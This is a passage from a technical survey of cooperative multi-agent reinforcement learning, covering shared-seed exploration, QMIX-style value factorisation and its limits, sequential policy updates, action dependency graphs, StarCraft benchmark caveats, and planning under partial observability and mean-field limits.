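If each agent explores independently, matches are rare. With $m$ actions and an exploration probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that all $N$ agents try a particular action that none of them currently favours is $(\varepsilon/m)^N$. For five agents with eight actions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is about one in a million. Bharadwaj and colleagues give all the agents the same random seed before training. The agents then draw the same random action at every step without exchanging messages, so every step is a match. The number of steps needed hardly grows with the number of agents. In the ten-agent game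 where everyone must choose action 2, the agents would try that joint action on half of the steps on average, compared with one step in 1,024 if they chose independently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests a catch of up to 50 tons. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 20 tons per agent, but if too few remain, the lake collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, agents can sustainably take 10 tons each per month, which gives each of them 120 tons over a year. Each method trained for a million steps.

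| Method | Catch per agent in a year, 5 agents | Catch per agent in a year, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared seed | 120 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 | 20 |
| independent Q-learning, own catch as reward | 20 | 20 |
| independent Q-learning, average catch as reward | 113 | 48 |

The last row gives the best result from three exploration rates. With five agents, learners rewarded with the group's average catch kept the lake healthy but divided the fish unequally. With 200 agents, they overfished it. Learners rewarded only for their own catch emptied the lake in the first month.

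The guarantee covers only common policies, which can be far worse than the best joint policy. In Bertsekas's example, where two agents avoid any cost only by acting differently, Kant-Q would have both play 0, because it never considers joint actions in which they differ. Two devices that share a radio channel have the same problem, since they need to take turns. If two common actions are exactly tied, the agents can also stay miscoordinated forever, because their estimates differ slightly.

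The method also works only if every agent uses it. If one agent always plays the same action, the others never see a match on any other action, so their Q-values for those actions stay at their random starting values. They may then choose an action because of its starting value alone, and they cannot detect the problem.

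## Deep reinforcement learning with joint training and separate action

The agents studied by Yongacoglu and colleagues never see each other's actions, even while they learn. Many designers can give agents more information during training, because robots can practise in a simulator that records everything and rely on their own sensors once deployed. Researchers call this *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, one program has the full state and every agent's observations and actions. It gives each agent a policy that needs only that agent's own observations.

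The methods below also replace tables with neural networks. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning refers to these networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers (*parameters*) that training tunes to reduce an error. It can take a long history of observations as input, whereas a table could not list all the possible long histories.

### What joint training removes

During joint training, the program can tell whether a poor result came from an agent's own action or from a teammate's exploration, as a joint-action learner can. It can also estimate the value of each joint action as a central controller would, and these values do not change when the agents change their policies.

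Joint training leaves other difficulties. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, too many to evaluate one by one. After training, each agent must also act without knowing what its teammates see. And the team can settle on a suboptimal joint policy that no agent can improve alone.

### Value factorisation

One way to avoid the ten billion joint actions is to build the team's value from one value per agent. *Value decomposition networks* (VDN), from 2017, use a sum:

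$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{u}) = \sum_i Q_i(h^i,u^i),$$

where $h^i$ is agent $i$'s own history and $u^i$ its action. QMIX, from 2018, allows any mixing function that never decreases when one agent's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_x(Q_1,\dots,Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial f_x}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

Either way, if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action has the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Researchers call this property *individual-global-max*. Ten agents with ten actions each need to compare only 100 values in total, and each agent can compare its own ten alone.

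Training resembles Q-learning. The program adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared difference between $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. It finds that joint action by letting each agent choose separately. In QMIX, the mixing function is a network whose weights are never negative. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, another network computes those weights from the state, so the state can influence the mixture in any way. The agents don't need the mixing network once training ends.

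### A reward that no monotone mixture can fit

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step game much like the climbing game. Each cell below shows the true reward and, in brackets, the value that the best monotone mixture gives it when the agents try all nine joint actions equally often.

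| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* | Agent 2 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *a* | 8 (−8) | −12 (−8) | −12 (−8) |
| Agent 1 plays *b* | −12 (−8) | 3 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Agent 1 plays *c* | −12 (−8) | 0 (1) | 5 (5) |

Agent 1 does better with *a* than with *c* if agent 2 plays *a*, but worse if agent 2 plays *c*. A monotone mixture cannot represent this reversal, because whichever of agent 1's actions has the higher $Q_1$ also has the higher $Q_{\text{tot}}$, whatever agent 2 does.

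Ranking *a* lowest gives the fit in the table, with a mean squared error of 36.22. Ranking it highest fits the 8 exactly but gives the other eight cells −5, which raises the error to 45.56. The best fit therefore leads both agents to play *c* and earn 5 instead of 8. A sum also leads them to play *c*, because its best fit ranks each agent's actions by their average rewards, which are −5.33 for *a*, −3 for *b* and −2.33 for *c*.

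The result depends on how often the agents try each joint action, since the training error gives more weight to frequent ones. If they played (*a*, *a*) twice as often as each of the others, the monotone mixture with the smallest error would rank *a* highest.

Training can also miss the best monotone fit. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran QMIX on a version of the game with the 3 and the 5 replaced by 0. Ranking *a* highest gives the smaller error in that version, 32 against 35.6, but QMIX learned values of about −7.8 for every joint action that includes *a* and about 0 for the rest.

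### Loosening the constraint

*QTRAN* (2019) drops the requirement that the agents' values reproduce the reward everywhere. It learns the joint value $Q$ with an unrestricted network, and a separate value function for each agent. In a one-step game, the agents' values must add up to $Q$ at the joint action they would choose, and to at least $Q$ at every other joint action. Suppose each agent in the game above values *a* at 4, *b* at 1.5 and *c* at 2.5. The sum equals the true reward of 8 at (*a*, *a*) and is at least the true reward everywhere else, so both conditions hold and both agents choose *a*. Values that lead to (*c*, *c*) cannot satisfy the conditions. They would have to add up to 5 at (*c*, *c*) and at least 8 at (*a*, *a*), so at least one agent would value *a* above *c*.

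In practice, QTRAN adds penalties for violating these conditions to the training error, so the networks satisfy them only roughly. QTRAN solved the small game in the paper that introduced it, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on games of the same kind, it had not converged by the end of training.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotone mixture but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look worse than the current choice. QPLEX (2021) uses a more complex mixture that can represent every value function with the individual-global-max property. ResQ (2022) adds a correction that can only lower the value of joint actions other than the current choice.

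Tao and colleagues study the joint actions at which these methods can stop, which they call *stable points*. A joint action is stable if, once the agents favour it, the next fit leads them to favour it again. A method is sure to find the optimum only if the optimum is the one stable point and every best fit preserves it. They give a game in which the optimum is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX, however small the reduced weight is. QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points. In ResQ the optimum is the only stable point, but some equally good fits lead away from it, so the agents can find it and then lose it.

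Their method, *multi-round value factorisation*, repeats the fit. In the game above, the first round leads to (*c*, *c*), with a reward of 5. The second round subtracts 5 from every reward and replaces negative results with 0. Only (*a*, *a*) still has a positive value, 3, and a monotone mixture can represent that table exactly. Tao and colleagues prove that if the fits are exact and there is little enough exploration, every round improves on the last until the team reaches the optimum. The method requires communication, because in each round every agent needs to know what all the others chose in the round before.

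### Trying good joint actions more often

Zhang and colleagues keep the monotone mixture and change how the agents explore. Each agent has an *optimistic* network as well as its ordinary one. The program updates the sum of the optimistic values much as in hysteretic Q-learning, so the sum rises faster than it falls. When an agent explores, it is more likely to choose actions with high optimistic values, rather than choosing uniformly at random. The team therefore tries promising joint actions more often, and those actions count for more in the training error.

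In the small game, QMIX with this kind of exploration valued (*a*, *a*) at 7.8 and every other joint action at about −6, and the sum used by VDN also ranked (*a*, *a*) first. In a simulated hunt, a capture earns 10 if at least two predators attempt it together, and a lone attempt brings a penalty. With a penalty of −2 or −4, ordinary QMIX learned never to attempt a capture and earned nothing. The optimistic versions of QMIX and VDN learned to hunt with either penalty, while ordinary VDN learned to hunt only when the penalty was −2.

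Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised optimistic estimate converges to the highest return an action can bring, but they don't prove that the whole algorithm finds the best joint policy. If rewards are random, the highest return may be due to luck, as in optimistic Q-learning. Here, though, a lucky return only leads the agents to explore that action more, and the ordinary network still decides how they act after training.

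*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the monotonicity constraint and lets the mixing network take any form. On two small games with a best reward of 12, this version learned the true reward table and both agents chose the optimum, while ordinary QMIX reached only 0 in one game and 10 in the other. It also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, averaged over five runs. For those tasks it also used a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states and a different training target, so removing the constraint does not explain all of the gain.

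Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why this works. They claim that if the networks fit every reward exactly but the agents' own choices don't together produce the optimum, training is at an unstable point and will move away. That cannot be right as it stands, because the training error there is zero and can never be negative, so the point is a minimum.

### When agents have to differ

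In *policy gradient* methods, each agent's network outputs a probability for every action instead of a value. Training raises the probabilities of actions that did better than expected. During training, a second network, the *critic*, sees the whole state and estimates the expected result.

Designers often have all the agents share one network to save data and computation. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a problem with this in the XOR game, where two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. With a shared policy, both choose action 1 with the same probability $\alpha$ and earn $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on average, which is at most 0.5. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the example to $n$ agents who earn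 1 only if a particular half of them plays 0 and the other half plays 1, or the reverse. The best shared policy earns $2/2^n$ on average, which is about 0.002 for ten agents.

Separate networks solve the XOR game, and Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradients can find either optimum. A shared network can also work if its input includes the agent's number, as QMIX allows. Value factorisation cannot represent the XOR rewards. If each agent has a unique best action, the factorised value function must undervalue one optimum, but this does no harm if the agents play the other. If either agent is indifferent, the function assigns a matching pair of actions the same value as a mismatched pair.

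Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, consider interchangeable agents with no identifying numbers. At every step, each agent draws and broadcasts a random number, and these numbers rank the agents. All of them use the same network, but each ignores the teammates ranked below it, so agents in the same situation can act differently. This method won every round of the XOR game, while methods with a shared deterministic policy won about half. A policy trained with four agents also worked in teams of two to eight on simulated control tasks, but one trained on two agents with three actions failed when a third agent joined.

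### Updating one agent at a time

With separate networks, simultaneous policy changes become a problem again. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with means −0.25 and 0.25 and variance 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The average reward is the product of the means, about −0.06. A *trust region*, which limits how far a policy may change in one update, lets each mean move by up to 1. Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because agent 2's mean is positive, while agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because agent 1's is negative. The average reward falls to about −0.56.

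If agent 2 waits for agent 1's update, it sees agent 1 at 0.75 and moves up to 1.25, and the average reward rises to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues build their method on this idea. The *advantage* of a joint action is its value minus the average value under the current joint policy. They show that the advantage always splits into one term per agent, each measuring what that agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it in the order. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive, the total is positive, for any order and any reward function.

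They use this to derive a procedure in which the agents update their policies in a random order, each accounting for the updates already made. They prove that the team's expected reward never falls and that every limit of the process is an equilibrium. The proof requires exact advantages and policies that give every action at least some minimum probability.

Like Bertsekas's agent-by-agent procedure, this one can stop at a poor equilibrium. In Tao and colleagues' game, a team that starts with random choices moves towards *c* from the first update, and a team at (*c*, *c*) stays there.

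The practical versions, HATRPO and HAPPO, replace exact advantages with estimates and the strict limits on policy change with ones that take less computation, so the proof does not cover them. On simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, both earned higher rewards than MAPPO, a popular policy gradient method that Kuba and colleagues ran with shared parameters. Researchers have since refined the sequential scheme, but *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) still describes convergence to an equilibrium as the usual theoretical goal.

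### Independent gradient ascent

Agents can also improve their policies without taking turns or sharing a critic. The theory covers *Markov potential games*, which are stochastic games with a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, that agent's expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. Every team is a Markov potential game, with the team's expected reward as $\Phi$.

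If each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the agents together follow the gradient of the potential function $\Phi$, although none knows $\Phi$. With small enough steps, $\Phi$ rises until no agent can improve alone. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Runyu Zhang, Na Li and others that such learners converge to an equilibrium.

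Independent learners may reach a poor equilibrium. In the game with two normal distributions, tiny simultaneous steps move the means from −0.25 and 0.25 towards 0 and 0, where neither agent can gain by moving alone, although moving both means in the same direction would raise the reward. In the two-action game with $a=5$, independent learners end at the bad equilibrium, (1,1), if both start with a probability below 1/12 of playing action 2.

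### Letting agents see some of each other's actions

In June 2025, Ding and colleagues gave conditions under which improving one agent at a time reaches the global optimum. Their agents act in order, and some see what certain teammates have just chosen. An *action dependency graph* shows who sees whose action.

In their smallest example, three agents stand in a line, and the reward is the sum of one term for agents 1 and 2 and another for agents 2 and 3. The team earns 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. With ordinary policies, (1,1,1) is an equilibrium. If agent 2 instead sees and copies agent 1's action, and agent 3 sees and copies agent 2's, then agent 1 has a reason to switch to 0, because the others will follow and the team will earn 2.

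It matters which agents see which others' actions. Suppose agents 1 and 3 act first, and agent 2 sees both and plays 1 only if both play 1. If agent 1 switches to 0, agent 2 follows but agent 3 doesn't, so the team's payoff stays at 1.2.

Ding and colleagues' condition uses a *coordination graph*, which links two agents if the long-run value of a joint action contains a term that depends on both of their actions. Number the agents in the order in which they act. Agent $i$ must see the actions of exactly those earlier agents who have a link to agent $i$ or to anyone after it:

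$$N_d(i) = N_c(\{i, i+1, \dots, n\}).$$

Here $N_d(i)$ is the set of agents whose actions agent $i$ sees, and $N_c(S)$ is the set of agents outside $S$ linked to an agent in $S$. If the condition holds and no agent can improve its response to any combination of actions it might see, the joint policy is globally optimal. On the line, the reason is the same as in dynamic programming. Agent 3 has a best reply to each action of agent 2. Agent 2 takes those replies into account and has a best reply to each action of agent 1. Agent 1 then only has to compare its own actions.

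How much the agents must see depends on the shape of the graph and on the order.

| Links between agents | Order | Actions each agent must see |
|---|---|---|
| line | from one end to the other | its predecessor's |
| ring | around the ring | its predecessor's and agent 1's |
| star | centre first | the centre's |
| star | centre last | all earlier agents' |
| every pair linked | any | all earlier agents' |

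Finding the best order is NP-complete in general, so Ding and colleagues use a quick heuristic. They also prove that a version of agent-by-agent improvement reaches a global optimum in finitely many steps if the condition holds, every agent sees the state, and there are no ties for the best action.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the long-run value splits into pairwise terms. Rewards often split this way, but if actions also change a shared state, two agents without a common reward term may still affect each other later. The agents also need a link fast enough to pass on their actions within each step, and someone has to set the order in which they do so. Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents with no outside help can't agree on an order without random numbers.

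In one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, agents reached the global optimum both when they saw all earlier actions and when they saw only those given by a sparse graph that meets the condition. Agents that saw no actions often got stuck short of it. The gains were smaller in the other tests. With traffic signals on a three-by-three grid, seeing neighbours' actions sped up learning but barely improved the final result over ten runs, perhaps because each signal observed only its own intersection. On a StarCraft map, QMIX did better with a sparse graph added but worse with a full one. Ding and colleagues made up the coordination graph for that map, so their theorem does not apply to it.

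### What the benchmark scores measure

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent, has been the usual test for these methods. Tao and colleagues used it to compare seven of them in 2026. The table counts the battle scenarios in which each method had the best or worst final win rate. Win rates within 0.05 of each other count as tied.

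| Method | Scenarios where best | Scenarios where worst |
|---|---|---|
| multi-round factorisation | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q (a monotone method from 2023) | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

QMIX does better in StarCraft than most of the methods that loosen its constraint. Tao and colleagues explain that one unit's action in a single step has little effect on a battle, so the reward is nearly monotone and the constraint does little harm. A high win rate in StarCraft is therefore weak evidence that a method can escape a bad equilibrium. Some maps are also too easy to show differences between methods. In 2021, Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO on three maps, two officially rated hard and one "super hard", and all three methods won 100% of battles.

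The ranking changes in tasks where one agent deviating alone incurs a large penalty. Tao and colleagues generated random one-step games in which few joint actions earn a positive reward. With three agents and five actions each, five of the 125 joint actions have positive rewards. Multi-round factorisation always found the best one, while QMIX and NA²Q found one of the worst of the five. With five agents and eight actions each, only eight of the 32,768 joint actions have positive rewards, and even multi-round factorisation often failed, though less often than the others.

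Results for the same method also vary between papers. In the hunting task, Zhang and colleagues found that Weighted QMIX and QTRAN eventually learned to hunt with a penalty of −4. Tao and colleagues, using eight predators and a penalty of −5, found that agents trained with existing methods mostly gave up on capturing prey. The harsher penalty, the training settings or both may explain the difference. On StarCraft, Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the period of heavy exploration to a million steps, and report that QMIX and VDN perform poorly with long exploration. Their method's lead over QMIX, measured with five runs on each of six maps, might be smaller with the shorter schedule.

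## Planning and learning when each agent sees only part of the state

Deep learning methods handle private observations by feeding each agent's history into a neural network, usually without any guarantee about the result. Planning is NEXP-complete when agents share neither the state nor their actions, so methods with an efficiency guarantee all cover only restricted classes of teams. These are mainly teams that share some information, very large teams, and teams in which no agent's actions affect a teammate's state.

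### What partial sharing buys

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, study teams that share information by a fixed protocol. Their main example is a one-step delay, where only each agent's latest observation is private. They also require the agents' combined observations to be informative about the state.

Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when only one of the two requirements holds. If the agents share everything but their observations reveal little about the state, the team still faces an ordinary POMDP. If the observations are informative but the agents don't share them, one agent might see the whole state but be unable to act on it or pass it on, leaving the teammate that acts to face a POMDP alone.

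The condition on observations is called *γ-observability*. Let $O(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the joint observation $y$ in state $x$. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state, the condition requires

$$\sum_y \Big|\sum_x O(y\mid x)\,\big(b(x)-b'(x)\big)\Big| \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_x \big|b(x)-b'(x)\big|,$$

where $\gamma$ is positive. In words, different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agents will observe. A sensor that shows the true state with probability $\gamma$ and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition. In the example with the hidden bit, where each private bit is right with probability 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.6. A team with fewer possible joint observations than states can never satisfy it, because some different beliefs then predict exactly the same observations.

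### Why a short memory is enough

Informative observations soon outweigh the agents' prior beliefs. Suppose two agents with one-step delayed sharing watch the hidden bit for ten steps and collect 20 bits, of which 16 are right, the average number. Each right bit multiplies the odds of the true state by four and each wrong bit divides them by four, so together the bits raise the odds by a factor of $4^{12}$, about 17 million. Someone who started at 99 to 1 against the truth would end up practically certain of it, as would someone who started undecided.

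The agents can therefore forget everything except the last $L$ steps of their common information and compute a belief as if they had known nothing before that. Liu and Zhang build on a result by Noah Golowich and colleagues to show that the expected error in this belief is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$L \ge C\,\gamma^{-4}\log(S/\varepsilon),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $C$ is a constant whose value they don't give. Halving $\gamma$ makes the window 16 times longer, while extra accuracy adds only a little to its length. The error is small on average, but a rare and misleading history can still produce a bad belief. Golowich and colleagues give a case in which no short memory would work for every history.

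### Planning over recent windows

With a known model and a one-step delay, the planner works as follows.

1. It lists every possible window of the last $L$ shared observations and actions.
2. For each window, it computes an approximate belief about the state and the agents' private observations.
3. It works backwards from the last step. For each window it chooses one prescription per agent, a rule that turns private information into an action.
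4. During play, each agent looks up its prescription for the current window and applies it to its own latest observation.

If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, a single step has 16 combinations of joint actions and observations. By step 20 there are at least $16^{19}$ possible histories, about $8 \times 10^{22}$, but only 4,096 possible windows of three steps.

The planner also works with probabilities instead of listing every prescription. An air jet with three settings and 32 possible sensor readings has $3^{32}$ deterministic prescriptions, but 96 probabilities describe any randomised one. The team's expected reward is linear in each agent's probabilities when its teammates' probabilities are fixed, so finding an equilibrium for one window takes polynomial time.

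If the agents don't know the model, a learning algorithm estimates it. The algorithm finds policies that visit the reachable states often enough, follows them, and then takes random actions for the length of a window. From these runs it estimates how likely each private observation is after each window, and how likely each next observation is after each joint action. It can calculate the effect of any prescription from these estimates, so it doesn't have to try each one.

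One program does all this, and it needs every agent's private observations during training. It then gives each agent a table. The agents must therefore agree in advance on the sharing protocol, the window length and the tables. Liu and Zhang leave a fully decentralised version as an open problem.

### What "quasi-polynomial" means

The learning algorithm's running time and the number of samples it needs are both at most

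$$(AO)^{\,C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}}\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, $H$ is the horizon and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. Such a bound is *quasi-polynomial*. Its exponent grows with the size of the problem, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm. The table compares typical functions of a problem size $n$.

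| $n$ | Polynomial, $n^3$ | Quasi-polynomial, $n^{\log_2 n}$ | Exponential, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 256 | 17 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁷⁷ |
| 1,024 | 1 billion | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A computer that does a billion operations per second would need 69 seconds for the quasi-polynomial entry at $n=64$ and nearly 600 years for the exponential one. At $n=256$, the quasi-polynomial method is also impractical.

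The bound is too large to be useful for small problems. For the hidden bit with two actions per agent, ten steps, $\gamma=0.6$ and an allowed error of 0.1, the exponent is about 55 even with $C=1$, and the bound is about $10^{67}$ samples. The team has only about $10^{12}$ ten-step histories, so remembering the full history would take less work. With the other values unchanged, a window as long as the exponent is shorter than the horizon only when the horizon exceeds about 70 steps. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of agents, because $A$ and $O$ count joint actions and joint observations.

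In practice much shorter windows can work. Liu and Zhang tested their algorithm on box pushing and the tiger problem, with horizons of three to seven steps, against two earlier methods that also plan from common information. Their algorithm got the highest reward in nine of the ten cases, while one of the earlier methods did slightly better in box pushing over three steps. At seven steps, their algorithm got 145.4 in box pushing, against 138.4 and 132.7 for the others, and 37.7 in the tiger problem, where both of the others lost reward.

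They also trained two popular deep learning methods on three simulated tasks, varying the delay before agents learned each other's information. Shorter delays led to faster learning and higher final rewards, except for one method on one task.

### Beliefs that must not depend on past strategies

Working backwards over windows also requires that a given piece of common information lead to the same belief whatever policies the agents used earlier. The planner solves the last step first, before it has chosen any earlier prescriptions, so it needs beliefs that don't depend on them.

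Signalling violates this condition. In the hidden-bit example, suppose that the agents see each other's actions but never each other's bits, and that agent 1 has just named 1. If its rule was to name its bit, the others now know that the bit was 1, and their belief that the state is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If its rule was to name 1 whatever its bit, their belief stays at 0.5. The common information is the same in both cases, but the belief it implies depends on agent 1's rule. The imaginary coordinator handles this by planning for every possible belief, but there may be infinitely many.

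With a one-step delay, the bit becomes common information before anyone acts again. The action then reveals nothing new, so agent 1 has no reason to signal and the belief is the same under either rule.

### From an equilibrium to the team optimum

For a team, the planner should choose the best joint prescription for each window instead of an equilibrium. Liu and Zhang prove that this one-step choice is NP-hard even for two agents. As in the two-action game with randomised actions, the joint problem is hard even though each agent's own problem is easy.

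They give several structures that make the choice easy:

- Only one agent affects the state at each step, and the team's reward is a sum of one term per agent.
- The agents form a chain in which each knows all the private information of the one before. The planner can then choose their actions in order, like the steps of a POMDP.
- Each agent has its own local state, observations and reward, which no teammate's actions affect.

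With any of these structures, an approximate team optimum can be found in quasi-polynomial time. Under general one-step delayed sharing, Liu and Zhang's theorem relies on the last structure, in which the team nearly splits into separate single-agent problems, leaving the agents almost nothing to coordinate. That is the main reason the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of agents.

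### Learning what to communicate

In Liu and Zhang's method the sharing protocol is fixed. A March 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues builds on it by letting the agents also decide what to share. Each time step has two stages. The agents first choose which of their past observations and actions to send to everyone, beyond a baseline that is shared automatically, and then choose their ordinary actions. The team maximises its reward minus a penalty for each item the agents choose to send.

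If the baseline is nonclassical, finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even with γ-observability. In the proof, one agent must solve an arbitrary POMDP, while two teammates get informative views of the state. When messages are heavily penalised, the team does best to send few or none, so the option to communicate doesn't help. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a partially nested baseline, in which an agent affected by a teammate's action knows what the teammate knew. The agents' own messages could still destroy this property, so the paper adds conditions like those You and Zhang use for linear teams.

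| Condition | Difficulty without it |
|---|---|
| agents decide what to share from common information only | NP-hard |
| nobody shares or uses a record of an action that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| the other agents' observations together distinguish any two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

The first condition restricts only the decision, so agents can still send private data.

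Beliefs in a partially nested team may still depend on past strategies. For example, if agents share their observations one step late but never share their actions, the belief about the current state depends on how they chose those actions. Liu and colleagues remove this dependence by supposing that the agents also share any action that affected the state and was based only on common information. Every agent can already compute such an action, since they know the rule and the information behind it, just as keeper 3 could compute the releases from the upper dams. The supposed sharing therefore doesn't change the best achievable reward. The planner solves the enlarged problem and translates the solution back to the original one.

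Under these conditions, planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time for eight baseline protocols. In four of them, agents share their actions late or never. Most of the eight also need one of the structures that make the one-step choice of prescriptions easy. The exception is a team of two in which agent 1 shares everything immediately and agent 2 shares one step late. Only agent 2 has private information when they act, so the planner can find agent 2's best reply to each of agent 1's actions and then pick the best pair.

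The experiments used the tiger problem and a three-by-three grid, with per-step rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. The baseline was a one-step delay. The table gives the average reward minus communication cost over ten steps, from 20 runs.

| Communication | Tiger | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| one-step delay only | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| extra sharing, 0.1 per item | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| extra sharing, 0.05 per item | 3.51 | 0.90 |
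| extra sharing, 0.01 per item | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| everything shared, free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

Lower communication costs improved results in both tasks. The last figure for the grid can't be close to the best possible, because agents with free information can always ignore it. Full sharing was the best option on the grid over four steps, with 0.48, so the learning algorithm seems to do worse as the horizon grows. A plausible reason is that full sharing creates many more histories to learn about.

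As in Liu and Zhang's method, one program has access to all the data during training and distributes the policies, including the rules for what to send.

### Very large teams of interchangeable agents

A team problem can also become easier as the team grows, if the agents are interchangeable and the cost depends only on how many agents take each action. Suppose each of $N$ agents plays 0 or 1 once, and the cost is the distance between the fraction playing 1 and one half. If the designer assigns 0 to half of the agents and 1 to the rest, the cost is zero. If all agents follow the same deterministic rule with no observations, the cost is 0.5. If each tosses its own fair coin, the average cost is 0.25 for two agents, about 0.04 for 100 and about 0.004 for 10,000. As $N$ tends to infinity, identical agents with private coins do as well as agents with assigned roles.

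Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2020), in *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams*, study *exchangeable* teams, in which swapping agents changes neither the cost nor the dynamics. They prove that with infinitely many agents, some team-optimal policy is *symmetric*, meaning that every agent uses the same rule, and has each agent randomise independently. The cost need not be convex. Such a policy is also nearly optimal for large finite teams.

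A small nonconvex team may not have a symmetric optimum. For such teams, *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) shows only that some optimal policy is exchangeable. The designer can build one by randomly shuffling the best assignment of roles, since every shuffle performs equally well. But shuffling correlates the agents' choices. If exactly half must play 1, learning that agent 1 plays 1 makes it slightly less likely that agent 2 does.

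A theorem by Bruno de Finetti explains why this problem disappears in the limit. If infinitely many agents make exchangeable choices, those choices behave as if the agents had all seen a common random signal and then acted independently by the same rule. Shared randomness doesn't lower the team's expected cost, so the team can do without the signal.

*Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, June 2026) extended the idea to agents who all depend on one hidden state. Each agent observes the state through its own noisy sensor, and the sensors are all of the same kind. The agents affect the state and the cost only through the proportion of them choosing each action. They share neither observations nor actions, which makes this the hardest information structure.

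In this model too, one rule for everyone is enough in the limit. For example, if half of the agents always play 0 and the other half always play 1, every agent can instead toss a coin at the first step and then repeat its first action forever. The proportions are the same at every step, however the state evolves. Bayraktar and Kara prove that any mixture of policies can be replaced by a single shared rule in this way, provided that agents remember their own past actions.

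If all $N$ agents use the optimal rule for the infinite team, their cost exceeds the true optimum by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The factor multiplying $1/\sqrt N$ can grow exponentially with time. With moderate constants it doubles at every step, so a horizon ten steps longer requires about a million times as many agents for the same guarantee. The paper's formula also needs a small correction, because it gives no gap for a team that acts once, while the coin-tossing example meets the assumptions and has a gap of about $0.4/\sqrt N$. Adding the error from the first step changes the factor but not the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

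These are planning results, so somebody must know the model, compute the common rule and install it in every agent beforehand. The agents then need only private random numbers. Computing the rule is still hard, because Bayraktar and Kara's dynamic program searches over functions of an agent's entire history. They suggest truncating the history as future work.

This theory doesn't fit teams like the air jets, because a jet's effect depends on its position. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) relaxes the requirement by allowing several kinds of agents, where only agents of the same kind share a rule.

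### When no agent affects another's state

In the last class of problems, each agent has its own local state and the agents interact only through their rewards, so no agent can signal to a teammate by changing the teammate's state. Examples are the two rovers at separate sites and a group of devices that manage their own batteries but share a radio channel.

Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies agents that see only their own local state, action and reward, and don't know how their own state responds to their actions. The method uses each agent's *occupancy measure* $\rho^i(x^i,u^i)$, the long-run share of time that agent $i$ spends in local state $x^i$ taking action $u^i$. Because the local states evolve independently, the long-run average reward of agent 1 in a game of two is

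$$\sum_{x^1,u^1,x^2,u^2} \rho^1(x^1,u^1)\,\rho^2(x^2,u^2)\,r^1(x^1,x^2,u^1,u^2).$$

This turns a game that runs over time into a one-step game in which each agent chooses an occupancy measure.

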